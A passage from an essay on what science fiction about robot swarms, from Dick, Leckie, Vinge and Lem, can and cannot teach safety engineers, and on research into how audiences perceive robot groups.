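Stories can suggest tests a team would not otherwise think of. After reading Dick, an engineer could wrap a robot's receiver in foil and see whether the robot stops. After reading Leckie, she could send two conflicting orders with the same valid key. After reading Vinge, she could replace one member of a trained group and repeat the group's tests. All three tests take little effort, and their results depend on the robots, so the novels need not be realistic.

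A story can also show a result of a design that its designers may not have considered. Academia's *Lem's Vision* (2017), an interview with the Lem scholar Jerzy Jarzębski, describes a society in Lem's *Observation on the Spot* whose surroundings make physical harm impossible. When children throw sand at a smaller child, the sand never reaches his face. In the novel, tiny machines spread through the environment provide this protection. It works, but people still feel ill will and have no outlet for it. An engineer might also ask who decides what counts as harm and how anybody could switch the machines off.

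Judging such stories by how many of their predictions came true would be a mistake. Jarzębski recalls an early Lem story in which a computer fills a vast space, though it would now be the size of a laptop. He argues that Lem's achievement was to draw conclusions from inventions in one field and apply them to others. Hayles gives Lem more credit as a forecaster, and she has a good case on swarm behaviour. But readers remember the forecasts that worked. To find out whether novelists are good at identifying hazards, a researcher would have to collect stories about robot groups without knowing how the technology turned out, and count the misses too.

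The case that stories mislead is also strong. All three stories about loss of control depend on machines that make more machines, which draws attention away from ordinary fleets. None includes anything like the backlog of requests in San Francisco, or the pilot in Melbourne who didn't know where his screen showed the wind speed. A safety team that took its list of hazards from these stories would prepare for impostors but overlook the need for enough staff to answer the cars' requests.

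Vivid scenarios can also influence a public debate more than their authors intended. The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the term "gray goo" in 1986 for tiny self-copying machines that consume all life on Earth. In 2004 he said he wished he had never used it, because of the fears it inspired.

### What audiences see in a group of robots

It is hard to establish how much fiction shapes people's opinions of robots. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019) studied eight years of text from Twitter, two news services and the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and found that both the public and the news media were positive about robots overall. So decades of stories about dangerous robots had not produced general hostility by then. But the study did not compare people who had read such stories with people who hadn't, and opinions about household gadgets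 may reveal little about opinions of drones.

People read intentions into groups of robots even without a plot. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026), audiences watched performances by three kinds of robot. One group reminded them of ants, cells and fish, and they often described it as cooperating towards shared goals. A second group reminded many of them of flying or floating creatures. Some thought these robots were curious or vulnerable, while others felt threatened and thought of military machines. Films may have influenced these reactions, but the audiences could also have been thinking of insects they had seen.

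Such impressions can affect decisions. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, people's preferences between teams depended more on how warm and competent a swarm seemed than on how well it did the task. These impressions depended partly on the distance between the robots, so an operator might trust one swarm more than another because of its spacing.

Researchers sometimes encourage these impressions. *Robots as Actors in a Film* (2019) describes a film acted by Kilobots, small robots that many laboratories use for swarm experiments. To bring the robots closer to the public, the film-makers presented battery charging as eating. In one scene the robots synchronise their movements with a standard algorithm, and in another they protest. Kilobots can synchronise in this way, but the protest is part of the plot, and a viewer who knows nothing about robots can't tell the difference by watching.

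A better study of fiction's influence would randomly assign operators to watch either a film about a hostile swarm or a film about something else. Both groups would then decide how to respond to the four robots that block an aisle and report a spill. By comparing how often each group isolated the robots, researchers could measure the film's effect on a decision that matters, including how often it led people to reject a true report.
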